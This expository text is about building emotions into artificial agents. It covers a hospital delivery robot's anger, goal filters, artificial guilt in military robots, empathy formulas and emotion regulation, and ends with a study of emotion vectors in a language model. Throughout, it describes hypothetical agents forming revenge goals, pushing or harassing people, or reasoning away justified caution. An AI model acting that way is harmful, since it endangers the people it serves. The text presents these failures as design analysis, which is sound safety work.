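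Emotions should not be able to change certain weights. Li and colleagues describe a path planner by Sidler and others that lets a robot's emotional state change its speed or how close it prefers to come. The robot's speed and completion times differed significantly from those of versions without emotion. In a hospital, anger shouldn't affect the robot's speed or preferred distance.

This design also prevents useful new goals, such as reporting a fallen drip stand. The designer can put "report damage" on the list with a weight near zero and let remorse raise the weight, but only if someone thought of that goal beforehand. The list also needs to be checked for harmful entries, such as "push", which was already on the list in the earlier example.

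### Giving anger a different goal

If the designer does want anger to create a goal, it can be a goal other than harm. In Roseman's theory, anger and frustration both arise when something blocks a person's goal and the person could do something about it, but another person causes anger, while a circumstance causes frustration. The goal of frustration is to overcome the obstacle. A designer could keep the conditions for anger and its effect on attention, but give it this goal instead of revenge.

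Much of human anger would remain if anger could not create the goal of getting even. Agneta Fischer and Ira Roseman measured a goal they called "coercion" with four statements. Three were about wanting the other person not to do it again, to realise they had gone too far, or to apologise, and only one was about getting even. People associated this goal more with anger than with contempt. The researchers chose the statements, so the three-to-one ratio doesn't measure what angry people want. But three studies by Edward Lemay and colleagues also found that people who recalled stronger anger wanted more strongly to change the other person's behaviour.

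"Overcome the obstacle" is a dangerous goal when the obstacle is a person, though. A robot trying to clear a corridor would achieve its goal whether the person stepped aside or the robot knocked them over. Roseman discusses the difference between *impelling* someone, which means persuading them and leaving them some choice, and *compelling* them, which leaves them none. He thinks "compel" describes human anger better, because angry people often want the change whether or not the other person is willing. A designer should instead limit a robot to impelling people.

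One way to do this is to define the goal by what the robot does, for example "ask twice, then report the blockage". Pushing doesn't help achieve this goal, and the robot can complete it even if the person never moves. The robot may still be stuck afterwards, but its delivery goal gives it a reason to take another route.

Reports can also hurt people. A porter who moves trolleys will block the corridor more often than anyone else, and he could lose his job if the robot files 15 reports a day with his name on them. The robot should report the place and time of a blockage and leave it to the staff to find out who was responsible.

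### Evidence for blame and an end to the goal

Even a mild goal is a mistake if it is aimed at the wrong person, so the robot should need evidence before it blames anyone. Suppose it must estimate a probability of at least 0.9 that the person heard the request, was able to move and had no good reason to stay. If it estimates the probabilities of these three conditions at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is about 0.68, which is below the threshold. Three equal estimates would each have to be about 0.97 to reach it.

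The robot will therefore rarely become angry, but this matters little. Without enough evidence, it can treat the blockage as a circumstance, respond with frustration and reroute. It can also gather more evidence by asking, "Are you all right?" If the patient who fainted doesn't answer, the robot should lower its estimate of the probability that the patient could have moved, and call a nurse.

The threshold depends on the robot's own estimates, which can be wrong even when the robot is confident. A robot might put the chance that someone heard it at 0.99 because its loudspeaker was working, even though the person is deaf. The designer should also prevent anger from lowering the threshold, since angry people tend to demand less evidence.

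Every goal that an emotion creates also needs a condition that ends it. Emotions can lead people to give up a goal. *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2007) describes a theory by Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird in which bad emotions arise when the chance of reaching a goal falls. The person may then try to solve the problem or give up the goal.

A robot needs explicit conditions for ending a goal. A goal to get a trolley moved could end when the corridor is clear, when the medicine has arrived by another route, when the robot withdraws its blame, or after ten minutes. The time limit is the most dependable of these because the robot can't cause it by harmful means. If the goal ended when the person left, the robot could frighten them away. An apology would also be a poor condition because a patient who has fainted can't give one.

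A time limit will sometimes end a legitimate goal too early, but the robot can form a new one if it meets the trolley again. The robot updates its goals many times a second, so the rule that creates the goal must fire only once for each event. Otherwise the rule would recreate an expired goal almost immediately.

### Goal filters in existing agents

These changes all depend on the designer writing the emotion rules correctly. A *goal filter* is a separate check that rejects forbidden goals before the agent plans for them.

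BDI agents already have similar filters for *norms*, which are rules about what an agent must, may or must not do. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes several designs that act at different points.

| Design | What it examines | How it deals with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| NBDI | Desires | Filters them out |
| NoA | Actions | Excludes them |
| Nu-BDI | Steps in a plan | Notes the constraints on each step and ranks plans by utility |
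| AORTA | Violations the agent becomes aware of | Forms a belief about the violation, which may trigger another norm or plan |

NBDI comes closest to a goal filter. If anger gave the robot a desire to make a nurse worse off, a filter on desires could remove that desire before planning began. A filter on actions, as in NoA, would leave the desire in place, and the robot would look for permitted ways to satisfy it, such as always delivering to her ward last. The robot needs both filters, because a filter on desires alone would let it squeeze past someone to deliver on time, since punctuality is a permitted goal.

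Ranking plans gives weaker protection. Suppose anger adds *w* to a plan's score for each unit of harm, as in the earlier formula, and a norm subtracts a penalty *P*. The norm outweighs the anger only while *P* is greater than *w*, so strong enough anger will override it. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes planners that weigh norms like this. One compares the utility of complying with a norm to the utility of violating it, including the effects on other goals. Weighing is sensible for a norm that should sometimes give way, such as keeping out of the staff lift, but not for a norm against injuring people.

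The BOID design gives an agent beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015) explains that such designs use these attitudes to define kinds of agent, such as social or selfish ones. A social agent puts its obligations before its desires, and a selfish one does the opposite. The designer has to keep this order fixed, because if emotions could change it, a social agent would become selfish whenever it got angry.

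*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) applies norms to agents that learn by trial and error. Its review of earlier designs includes agents that can choose to violate a norm. In one framework, an agent considers which goals a norm would hinder and what punishment it might receive, and a profile such as "social", "rebellious" or "opportunistic" guides its choice of goals. Such agents are useful for studying how norms work in a society, but a hospital robot shouldn't be able to decide that knocking someone over is worth the punishment.

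### Filtering before pruning

A filter can correctly reject a goal and still leave the robot with nothing to do. In the earlier example, anger raised the weight of pushing from 0.3 to 0.9, and the robot kept only goals within 0.1 of the highest weight, so only pushing remained. If a filter then rejects pushing, the robot has no goal left.

If the robot filters first, it removes pushing before it calculates the cut-off. The highest remaining weight is 0.7, for rerouting, so the cut-off is 0.6. Asking has a weight of 0.65, so it also stays, as it would if the robot were calm.

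| Anger multiplies the weight of pushing by | Goals left if the robot prunes first | Goals left if it filters first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reroute, ask | Reroute, ask |
| 2.6 | Reroute | Reroute, ask |
| 3 | None | Reroute, ask |

A forbidden goal causes harm by being compared with other goals, even if the robot never pursues it. The robot should therefore remove forbidden goals before any step that compares goals.

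Filtering goals before pruning means checking every goal. This takes almost no time if the check only looks up each goal in a list, but predicting the consequences of every possible plan would take up the time that pruning was meant to save. A reasonable compromise is to check goals against the list before pruning, and to check the consequences of the chosen plan just before carrying it out.

This second check may reject one plan after another, which is a further reason to give the robot a safe default, such as stopping and calling a member of staff. The designer should store the default separately from the list of goals, so that the filter can't remove it either. Programmers also have to specify what the program does when the list is empty, because if it goes back to the unfiltered list, the robot will push.

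Stopping isn't always safe. A robot that stops in a lift doorway traps the people inside, and one that stops in front of a fire door blocks an escape route. The default might instead be to move slowly to the nearest clear stretch of wall, if there is a free path, and then call for help. If the robot resorts to this several times a day, its filter is probably too strict or its weights are wrong.

### Harm that the rules don't describe

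Even a filter applied in the right order rejects only what its rules cover. If it forbids pushing, hitting and threatening, a robot angry at a nurse could still follow her while sounding its chime, or wait outside a storeroom so that she couldn't get out, because sounding a chime and waiting are both permitted. The robot's goal could also have a harmless name, such as "teach staff to keep the corridor clear".

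A longer list of forbidden actions doesn't solve this. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the robot's 4,096 possible sequences of four actions would need 34 hours to cover one goal in one corridor. The reviewer also couldn't forbid a sequence permanently, because an action such as waiting outside a storeroom is harmless when nobody is inside.

The designer could instead forbid anything that leaves a person worse off. This rule covers the chime and the storeroom, but the robot has to predict who will be worse off, and the filter is only as accurate as that prediction. If the robot has no concept of a nurse missing her break, it won't count this as harm. The rule is also too broad, because delivering to one ward first always makes another ward wait.

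An allow-list instead rejects every goal except a few approved ones, such as rerouting, asking, reporting and calling for help. It rejects revenge even under a new name, because the new name isn't on the list. It also excludes good goals that nobody foresaw, although a robot that finds a leaking pipe can still call for help. For emotion-generated goals, this loss seems acceptable. However, the list doesn't restrict how the robot pursues an approved goal, so following the nurse with the chime might count as asking.

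Agents could also learn norms that their designers left out. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* describe EMIL-A, a design that recognises new norms and forms beliefs and goals based on them. But a robot that learned from busy staff might conclude that squeezing past patients is normal. Letting the robot learn new prohibitions but never relax old ones would be safer.

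Unlike all of these filters, limits on what the robot can physically do don't require it to recognise harm. A motor too weak to knock anyone over protects people whatever the robot's goal, and a chime that can sound only twice a minute is hard to use for harassment.

### Emotion as feedback

A more drastic design stops emotions from influencing the current choice. The robot still appraises events, but the resulting emotion changes only what it learns. Baumeister and colleagues argue that emotion mostly works this way in people. They distinguish full conscious emotion, which builds up slowly, from *automatic affect*, a sense that something is good or bad that may take only a tenth of a second. They argue that conscious emotion usually comes too late to guide an action in a fast-changing situation, and that its main use is to make people think about what happened and revise the if–then rules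 they act on.

Their example is an early human who meets a tiger in a meadow and is already running when they feel fear. The fear becomes attached to the meadow, so the person avoids it next time. The delivery robot could learn the same way. A child runs out of a side room, and the robot's collision system stops it in time. Fear then prompts the robot to look for the cause, which was its speed as it passed an open door. It adds the rule "if a side door is open, slow down" and stores a negative mark against passing open doors at full speed. The next day, this mark influences its choice before any child appears.

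People also learn to predict how they will feel after an action and use the prediction to choose. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that people would ideally expect strong emotions, so that the prediction guides them, but that the emotions themselves would fade quickly. A designer can build an agent this way by giving predicted emotions a large weight in its choices and making actual emotions fade quickly.

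In *Does Emotion Cause Behavior (Apart from Making People Do Stupid, Destructive Things)?*, Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues report on a 2008 search of more than 4,000 articles in a leading psychology journal. The search found nearly 400 tests of whether an emotion explained the effect of a situation on what people did or judged. Only 17 per cent of the tests on behaviour were statistically significant. The meta-analysis *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (2016) found significant results in 22 per cent of tests of current emotions and 87 per cent of tests of anticipated ones.

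These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If emotions did affect behaviour, but each study had only one chance in six of detecting the effect, only about 17 per cent of the tests would be significant. The 87 per cent comes from far fewer studies, because researchers had rarely tested anticipated emotions.

Experiments with a "mood-freezing pill" provide more direct evidence. Researchers gave people a placebo and told them it would keep their mood the same for about an hour. Sad people normally help others more than people in a neutral mood do, but those who had taken the pill did not. Brad Bushman, Baumeister and Colleen Phillips used the same method with people who had just been insulted. Anger normally made them more aggressive, but not when they believed that nothing could improve their mood. This suggests that they attacked to feel better.

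In *Do Emotions Cause Actions?*, Scarantino (2017) rejects the conclusion that emotions don't cause behaviour. Hunger causes eating even though eating reduces hunger. In the same way, sadness can cause someone to help even if they do it to cheer themselves up. He also doubts that the supposed pill changes nothing else in people's minds. On his account, an emotion brings an *action tendency*, an urge that takes priority over others and that a person can then control or give in to. Angry people tend to approach and attack, whereas a mere sense that something is bad would make them avoid it.

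An emotion doesn't have to produce the same action every time to count as a cause. Scarantino compares it to smoking, which causes cancer by making it more likely. More broadly, researchers still disagree about how specific these effects are. Lench, Flores and Bench claimed in 2011 that happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety each bring specific changes in behaviour, thinking and physiology. Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues challenged their analysis in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (2013).

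Scarantino is probably right that human anger carries an urge to attack, but a designer can leave that urge out. The mood-freezing results suggest another danger. If a robot chooses actions by the emotions it expects, and it expects revenge to relieve its anger, it will seek revenge even if no rule creates that goal. In DAYDREAMER, imagining revenge already produced a positive emotion. In this kind of feedback design, harming someone must never improve the robot's predicted emotional state.

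Feedback also comes too late to prevent the first accident. The robot learns to slow down at open doors only after a near miss, so it should have as many of its near misses as possible in simulation. Fear of contact should continue to rule out actions immediately, because an imminent collision leaves no time to learn.

Anger has no such urgency, so it can be restricted to feedback. After a week of blocked corridors, the robot could learn that trolleys usually stand outside the kitchen at two o'clock, and it could then set off five minutes earlier.

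## Adding guilt, empathy and emotion regulation as restraints

A designer can add a second emotional process that counteracts anger, instead of restricting what anger can do. Guilt seems to do this in people. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) cites research by Tangney and others which found that people who are prone to guilt get angry as easily as anyone else, but when angry they tend to talk the matter over or correct the problem, and are less inclined to attack.

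The same paper separates guilt, which concerns something a person did and motivates them to repair the damage, from shame, which concerns what kind of person they are and motivates them to hide. A designer would want to copy guilt and leave shame out, because a delivery robot that has knocked over a drip stand should report it.

### Guilt in a military robot

One of the most detailed designs for artificial guilt is for armed robots. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype in which guilt changes a robot's behaviour during a mission. Arkin and Ulam believe the method would also work in other areas, such as eldercare. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, gives a longer account. Their robot has an "ethical governor", a filter that checks each proposed use of lethal force against the laws of war. The adaptor deals with attacks that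 the governor allowed but that turned out worse than predicted.

Before firing, the robot estimates how many civilians and friendly soldiers the attack will harm and how much it will damage civilian buildings. Afterwards, it uses its sensors and reports from people on the ground to estimate what actually happened. If the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the robot's guilt rises by

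*a* · (Σ *σk* · *xk* + *τ* − *θ*)

Each *xk* is an amount of one kind of harm, and *σk* is its weight. *τ* comes from the human operator, whose criticism can also raise guilt, and *θ* is a threshold set for each robot before the mission. The factor *a* is smaller for more important missions. Arkin and colleagues adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation.

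| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive class. Once guilt exceeds a class's threshold, the robot can't use those weapons for the rest of the mission. If guilt reaches its maximum (100 in the example), the robot loses all its weapons but can still do work such as reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission. The restrictions last until people review what happened, unless an operator overrides them and explicitly accepts responsibility.

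In one simulated mission of medium importance (*a* = 0.75), an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It drops a bomb after predicting no harm to civilians, but two civilians die and the blast badly damages a nearby building. The guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25), or 57.75, which is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and causes more civilian casualties. Its guilt then reaches 100, which disables its remaining weapons.

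The guilt restrained the robot only after civilians had died. It made the robot switch to a less destructive weapon for the second attack, but that attack also killed civilians, and the robot had to stop only after those deaths.

The formula also responds more to surprise than to harm. Of the 77 points before scaling, 75 came from damage beyond the allowed level and only 2 from the deaths. If the robot had correctly predicted the deaths and the damage, its self-assessment would have added no guilt. The factor *a* weakens the restraint further on important missions, where the same attack adds only 38.5 points (*a* = 0.5). The robot could then repeat the attack once and still be below 100.

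Arkin and colleagues stress that they chose all these numbers arbitrarily to demonstrate the idea. They had implemented the adaptor only in simulation, and had not yet implemented the part of the design that would use the review to add new prohibitions. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a later project on how robots could reconcile the differing results of several ethical frameworks.

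A hospital could use the same mechanism before anyone is injured. The delivery robot's guilt could rise whenever it comes closer to someone than it predicted, even without touching them. At 30 points the robot could lose its top speed, at 60 its access to busy corridors, and at 100 it could park and call a member of staff. Since the guilt never falls by itself, a faulty distance sensor would soon put the robot out of service, which is inconvenient but appropriate.

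### Guilt among agents that can exploit each other

Guilt can also put an agent at a disadvantage if others don't have it. Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, using a game called the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents play ten rounds, and in each round they both choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

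An agent's guilt is a counter that goes up by one each time it does something it considers wrong. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent can punish itself by paying a cost *γ*, which lowers the counter again. In the basic model, agents either feel guilty after any wrongdoing or never feel guilty. A *repentant* agent defects in the first round, pays *γ*, and then cooperates. An *unrepentant* one also pays *γ* but keeps defecting, and pays again every round. A plain defector never feels guilty. (These names are simpler versions of the original codes.)

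In the first version of the model, agents feel guilty whatever their partner does. In the second, they feel guilty only if the partner cooperated or also showed guilt. The table gives the average payoff per round when *γ* is 1.1.

| Agent | Partner | Guilt regardless of the partner | Guilt that depends on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repentant | Plain defector | −1.01 | 0 |
| Plain defector | Repentant | 1.80 | 0 |
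| Repentant | Repentant | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Unrepentant | Repentant | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Plain defector | Plain defector | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, a repentant agent that meets a plain defector loses 1.1 points for its own defection and then one point in each of the other nine rounds. In the second, it feels no guilt towards the defector and keeps defecting, so neither gains anything.

The model then lets a population of 100 agents evolve by imitation. An agent with payoff *fA* copies one with payoff *fB* with probability

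*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*β*(*fB* − *fA*)))

Here *β* sets how strongly payoffs influence imitation. The study set *β* to 1, so an agent that earns 0 copies one that earns 0.79 about 69 per cent of the time. When guilt didn't depend on the partner, plain defectors took over at all three guilt costs shown. Repentant agents could take over from the defectors only when guilt did depend on the partner and its cost was 1.1, the intermediate value.

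This follows from the payoffs. If *γ* is 0.5, an unrepentant agent gets 1.3 with a repentant partner, while two repentant agents get only 0.85 each, so an agent does better if it feels guilty but carries on as before. If *γ* is 10, two repentant agents average −0.1, which is worse than the 0 that two plain defectors get.

Finding out whether a partner feels guilty may also take effort. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore add a further cost, *γs*, for agents whose guilt depends on their partner. When everyone interacts with everyone, repentant agents that don't check their partner save this cost and do better than those that do. But plain defectors then exploit them, and agents that check can in turn displace the defectors, so the population may go round in a cycle. In the ten-round game above, checking agents have the advantage over plain defectors in a large population if

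*γ* + 11*γs* < 9

If *γ* is 1, *γs* has to be below about 0.73.

Guilt-prone agents do better if agents interact only with their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. When checking reduced an agent's payoff by 0 or 0.1, repentant agents that check dominated across a wide range of guilt penalties, from about 1 to 8. In networks where a few agents had many connections, even agents that feel guilt without checking became common when cooperation brought a larger benefit. Guilt-prone agents formed clusters that protected them from defectors. A journal version, *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025), reports the same pattern, and its simulation software is public.

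These are working simulations, but of very simple agents. No agent defects by accident, and giving up payoff to show guilt is always an honest signal. An agent that could display guilt without this loss would exploit the repentant ones, and a robot can play a recorded apology without losing anything. Guilt in these simulations also comes after the harm. Two repentant agents average 0.79 instead of 1 because both defect in the first round.

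The results matter most where agents with different owners compete, for instance if delivery robots from several companies share the same lifts. A hospital that owned all its robots could program them to cooperate instead. A robot's guilt towards people should never depend on whether they show guilt too, because it would then have no restraint towards a rude visitor or anyone it wrongly blamed. Anger makes people quicker to blame others, so if anger had the same effect on the robot, its guilt would switch off when it was most needed.

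A designer can make guilt take effect earlier by having the robot predict it and count it against any plan that would do harm. But strong enough anger can outweigh predicted guilt, just as it can outweigh a penalty for breaking a norm, so the robot still needs a fixed prohibition.

### A conscience built from emotional tags

Borotschnig suggests that the emotional tags his proposed agent attaches to its memories could also help people control it. The agent would use a limited vocabulary of emotions that people can read. Its designers could then see which emotion led to which action, and penalise unsuitable pairings while training it in a virtual environment. For example, if the delivery robot's logs showed "anger" followed by "drive closer", the designers could correct this before the robot met a patient.

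He also suggests an "emotional conscience" that puts the agent in a negative state whenever it departs from behaviour that helps others. The conscience could act sooner than Arkin and Ulam's guilt because the tag from one incident would discourage similar actions later, even in a somewhat different situation. But like a filter that forbids harm, it works only if the agent recognises the harm.

Borotschnig warns that an internal state labelled "fear" may not mean what fear means to a person, and that the link between emotions and actions may fail in unfamiliar conditions or when someone deliberately manipulates the agent. He considers readable emotions necessary for safety but not sufficient, and thinks such an agent may need continued retraining and oversight. His proposal is only an outline of a program, so nobody yet knows how well the conscience would restrain the agent.

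### Empathy and a stake in others' welfare

Empathy responds to someone else's state, so it could restrain an agent that has done nothing wrong yet. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose starting with a robot that can itself be harmed, built from soft materials with many sensors. It would keep its internal condition within safe limits, as living things do. They also suggest two provisional rules for the robot, to feel good and to feel empathy. Hurting people would then be bad for the robot too, if it registers their harm as its own.

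Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues develop this idea in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising what people feel and responding appropriately, while neglecting affect. They say this risks producing machines that behave like sociopaths. Li and colleagues describe a related gap in conversational systems trained on human ratings. These systems learn which comforting phrases people rate highly but get no feedback on whether they have comforted anyone.

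Both papers on vulnerable machines are proposals, but Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man have since tested part of the idea in simulation. Their agents learned by trial and error to keep their own internal states within limits. They began to help each other only when a partner's distress directly worsened their own state; observing the distress was not enough. This result supports the claim that an agent needs a stake in others' welfare. It doesn't show that the agent must also be vulnerable, because a programmer could put the partner's state directly into the reward.

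Leaving vulnerability out of the delivery robot would be safer. A patient who is about to fall may grab the robot and damage it. If the robot is trying to protect its own body, it has a reason to drive away, and its empathy has to be strong enough to outweigh that reason. Without vulnerability, the robot doesn't have that reason and can stand still.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, has analysed how a reward for other people's welfare might work in the human brain. In *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (2024) and later essays, he suggests that people find it rewarding when someone they like seems happy and unpleasant when that person seems to suffer. In his account, the effect depends on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy. A simple version for a robot would be

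*r* = *k* · *s* · *v*

Here *v* is the robot's estimate of how the person feels, from −1 to 1, and *k* is how much that person matters to it. The sign *s* is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Suppose a patient is in pain, with *v* at −0.8 and *k* at 1. If the robot treats the patient as a friend, it gets a reward of −0.8 and has a reason to help. If it treats the patient as an enemy, the two minus signs cancel and it gets a reward of +0.8 for the same pain.

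Reversing the sign therefore turns sympathy into a desire for harm, like the one anger creates. Anger is also the emotion most likely to reverse the sign, because it begins with the judgement that someone has done wrong. A designer who added this kind of sympathy to restrain anger would give the robot a second reason for revenge. It is better to leave *s* out of the formula and never let *k* fall below zero.

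Even then, the robot may care more about some people than others. Suppose *k* is 1 for a patient it sees every day and 0.3 for a new one. The familiar patient's mild discomfort (*v* = −0.3) then counts for more than the new patient's severe pain (*v* = −0.8), which contributes only −0.24. Human guilt has a similar bias. Cimpeanu and colleagues report that people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders. A hospital can give every patient the same *k*, but it can't as easily make the robot equally good at reading everyone's feelings. If the robot estimates *v* from faces and voices, a patient who has fainted gets no sympathy because they show no distress.

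The reward also depends on what the robot detects, which may differ from how people actually feel. A robot that finds suffering unpleasant can avoid the wards where people suffer, and Byrnes notes that people have a similar incentive to look away. The robot could also learn to deliver sedatives before other medicines, because sedated patients look calm. Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about people, so it is useful to designers as a warning but doesn't provide a tested way to build sympathy.

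### Decay and reappraisal

Emotion regulation works on the anger itself. With *decay*, an emotion weakens over time. With *reappraisal*, the agent reinterprets the event that caused the emotion.

Decay is easy to program, but it may be too slow to prevent harm. In the earlier example, pushing was the robot's only goal while anger multiplied the weight of pushing by more than about 2.7, and it remained an option until the multiplier fell below 2. Suppose the multiplier is 1 + 2*E*, where *E* is the intensity of the anger. If *E* starts at 1 and halves every ten minutes, pushing is the robot's only goal for about two and a half minutes and remains an option until ten minutes have passed, so the person in the corridor would be in danger for all ten minutes.

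Tibor Bosse, Matthijs Pontier and Jan Treur built a computational model of regulation based on the work of the psychologist James Gross. According to Gross, people can regulate an emotion by choosing or changing their situation, by directing their attention, by reinterpreting what is happening, or by modifying their response. In the model, each element *i*, such as the situation or its interpretation, has an emotional value *vi* and a weight *wi*. The agent compares its emotion *E* with the level it prefers, *E*norm, and adjusts the elements to reduce the difference:

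*vi* ← *vi* − *αi* · (*E* − *E*norm) ÷ *d*max

*E* ← *β* · *E* + (1 − *β*) · Σ *wi* · *vi*

The factor *αi* sets how readily the agent changes each element, *d*max is the largest difference expected, and *β* now sets how long an emotion persists. Bosse and colleagues ran the model in simulations to reproduce Gross's description of how people regulate their emotions, not to control a robot.

Suppose the delivery robot uses these equations when someone steps in front of it. Its only element is its interpretation of how dangerous the situation is, which has a weight of 1. Fear and perceived danger both start at 0.9, and the preferred level of fear is 0.3. *α* is 0.3, *β* is 0.7 and *d*max is 1. The robot won't squeeze past anyone while its fear is above 0.5.

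| Step | Perceived danger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

In the first step, for example, fear is 0.6 above the preferred level, so perceived danger falls by 0.3 × 0.6, to 0.72. Fear then becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.85.

After five steps, which take half a second at ten steps a second, the robot is willing to squeeze past, although the person hasn't moved. Perceived danger fell only because the robot was more afraid than it preferred to be, and the equations include no check on whether the corridor had become safer. This is quite realistic as a description of people, who do talk themselves out of justified fears, but in a robot it disables a useful warning of danger.

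The robot should therefore lower its estimate of danger only when it has new evidence. If the person walks away and perceived danger drops to 0, persistence alone brings fear down from 0.9 to 0.63 and then to 0.44, so no further regulation is needed to get it below 0.5 in two steps.

Reappraisal is more useful against anger, where the first interpretation is often wrong. Once the robot has evidence that the person couldn't move, it can withdraw its blame, which removes the cause of the anger immediately. With decay, the robot would stay angry at a patient who had fainted. But the robot should keep the facts that made it angry. If it calms down by deciding that a blocked fire door doesn't matter, nobody will clear the door, so it should lower its anger and still report the blockage.

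The same danger arises when an agent revises its emotions between tasks. Borotschnig suggests that an agent could gradually soften traumatic memories by reprocessing them offline, in a kind of artificial dreaming. Suppose the robot weakens its worst memory of squeezing past someone, which has a tag of −1, by 10 per cent each night. In the earlier example, the weighted average of its four memories was slightly negative. After two nights, the tag is −0.81 and the average is slightly positive, so the robot again has a reason to squeeze past, although it has learned nothing new about the risk. The robot should soften a tag like this only after people have found and fixed the cause of the accident.

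## How emotion representations affect a language model's behaviour

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nobody writes its responses to failure or insult by hand, so it contains no rule like FEELER's that turns anger into a goal to harm. It can still have internal states that correspond to emotions and change what it does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on these states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models.

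### Why a model trained on text represents emotions

A language model first learns, during *pretraining*, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, mostly by people. Representing emotions helps it do this because, as Anthropic points out, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. If a story begins with a porter finding the corridor blocked for the fifth time that morning, a model that represents him as angry will predict his next words better than one that represents only the blocked corridor.

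In *post-training*, developers teach the model to play one character, usually a helpful assistant. They specify that the assistant should be honest and avoid harm, but they can't cover every situation. In situations they haven't covered, the model may fall back on what it learned about people, including their emotional reactions. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

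Post-training also changes which emotions are active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it strengthened "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". So the developers influence the model's emotions without designing them, whereas Li chose each of the seven emotions in NARS.

This account explains why a model would represent emotions, but it doesn't establish that these representations affect the assistant's own behaviour. A model could represent anger to predict what angry customers write, and never use that representation when it answers a question as the assistant. Experiments are needed to test whether the assistant uses it.

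### From stories to vectors

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. An *emotion vector* is a direction in these activations that corresponds to an emotion concept. To find these vectors, the researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each emotion, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations.

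They then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all the emotions, which removes what the stories have in common and leaves the differences between emotions. For example, suppose each activation is just two numbers, and the averages are (5, 1) for calm stories, (5, 3) for angry stories and (5, 2) for sad ones. The mean is (5, 2), and subtracting it leaves (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The 5, which may reflect only that the texts are stories, disappears because all three averages share it.

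Subtracting the mean doesn't remove everything unrelated to emotion. If the angry stories contained more dialogue than the others, the "angry" vector would partly represent dialogue. The researchers therefore also removed components of the activations that could confound the results.

Because the model wrote the stories, the vectors capture what it associates with each emotion word, which may differ from what a psychologist means by that word. Anthropic tested the vectors on a large and varied collection of other documents, and each was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. Similar emotions also had similar vectors.

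In a stricter test, a user tells the model that they have taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. Only the size of the dose changes between prompts. As it rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model responds. The vectors can't be responding merely to frightening words, because only the number differs, so the model has to work out what the dose means for the person who took it.

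This resembles appraisal, although the danger is to the user. Other cases are closer to an emotion in the functional sense, because the event interfered with a task the model was doing. The "desperate" representation became active late in a coding session, when the model registered that it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it could still process. The "surprised" representation rose sharply when a user asked the model to review an attached contract but there was no attachment.

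### What the vectors do to preferences

The researchers next tested whether the vectors are related to what the model prefers. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between two at a time. They presented every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices (64 × 63). Order matters because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

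From these choices they calculated an *Elo score* for each activity. Elo scores come from chess, where they rank players by their results against each other. Here an activity "wins" when the model chooses it, and it gains more by beating an activity with a high score than one with a low score. On the usual chess scale, the probability that the model prefers an activity with score *R*A to one with score *R*B is

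*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A) ÷ 400))

An activity wins half the time against one with an equal score, and about 91 per cent of the time against one that scores 400 points lower.

Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with an activity's Elo score at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74, so each vector alone accounts for roughly half of the variation in the scores. These correlations are strong, but the content of the activity could explain both the vector's activation and the model's preference, without either influencing the other. For example, a description of fraud is unpleasant to read, and the model's developers have also trained it to refuse to help with fraud.

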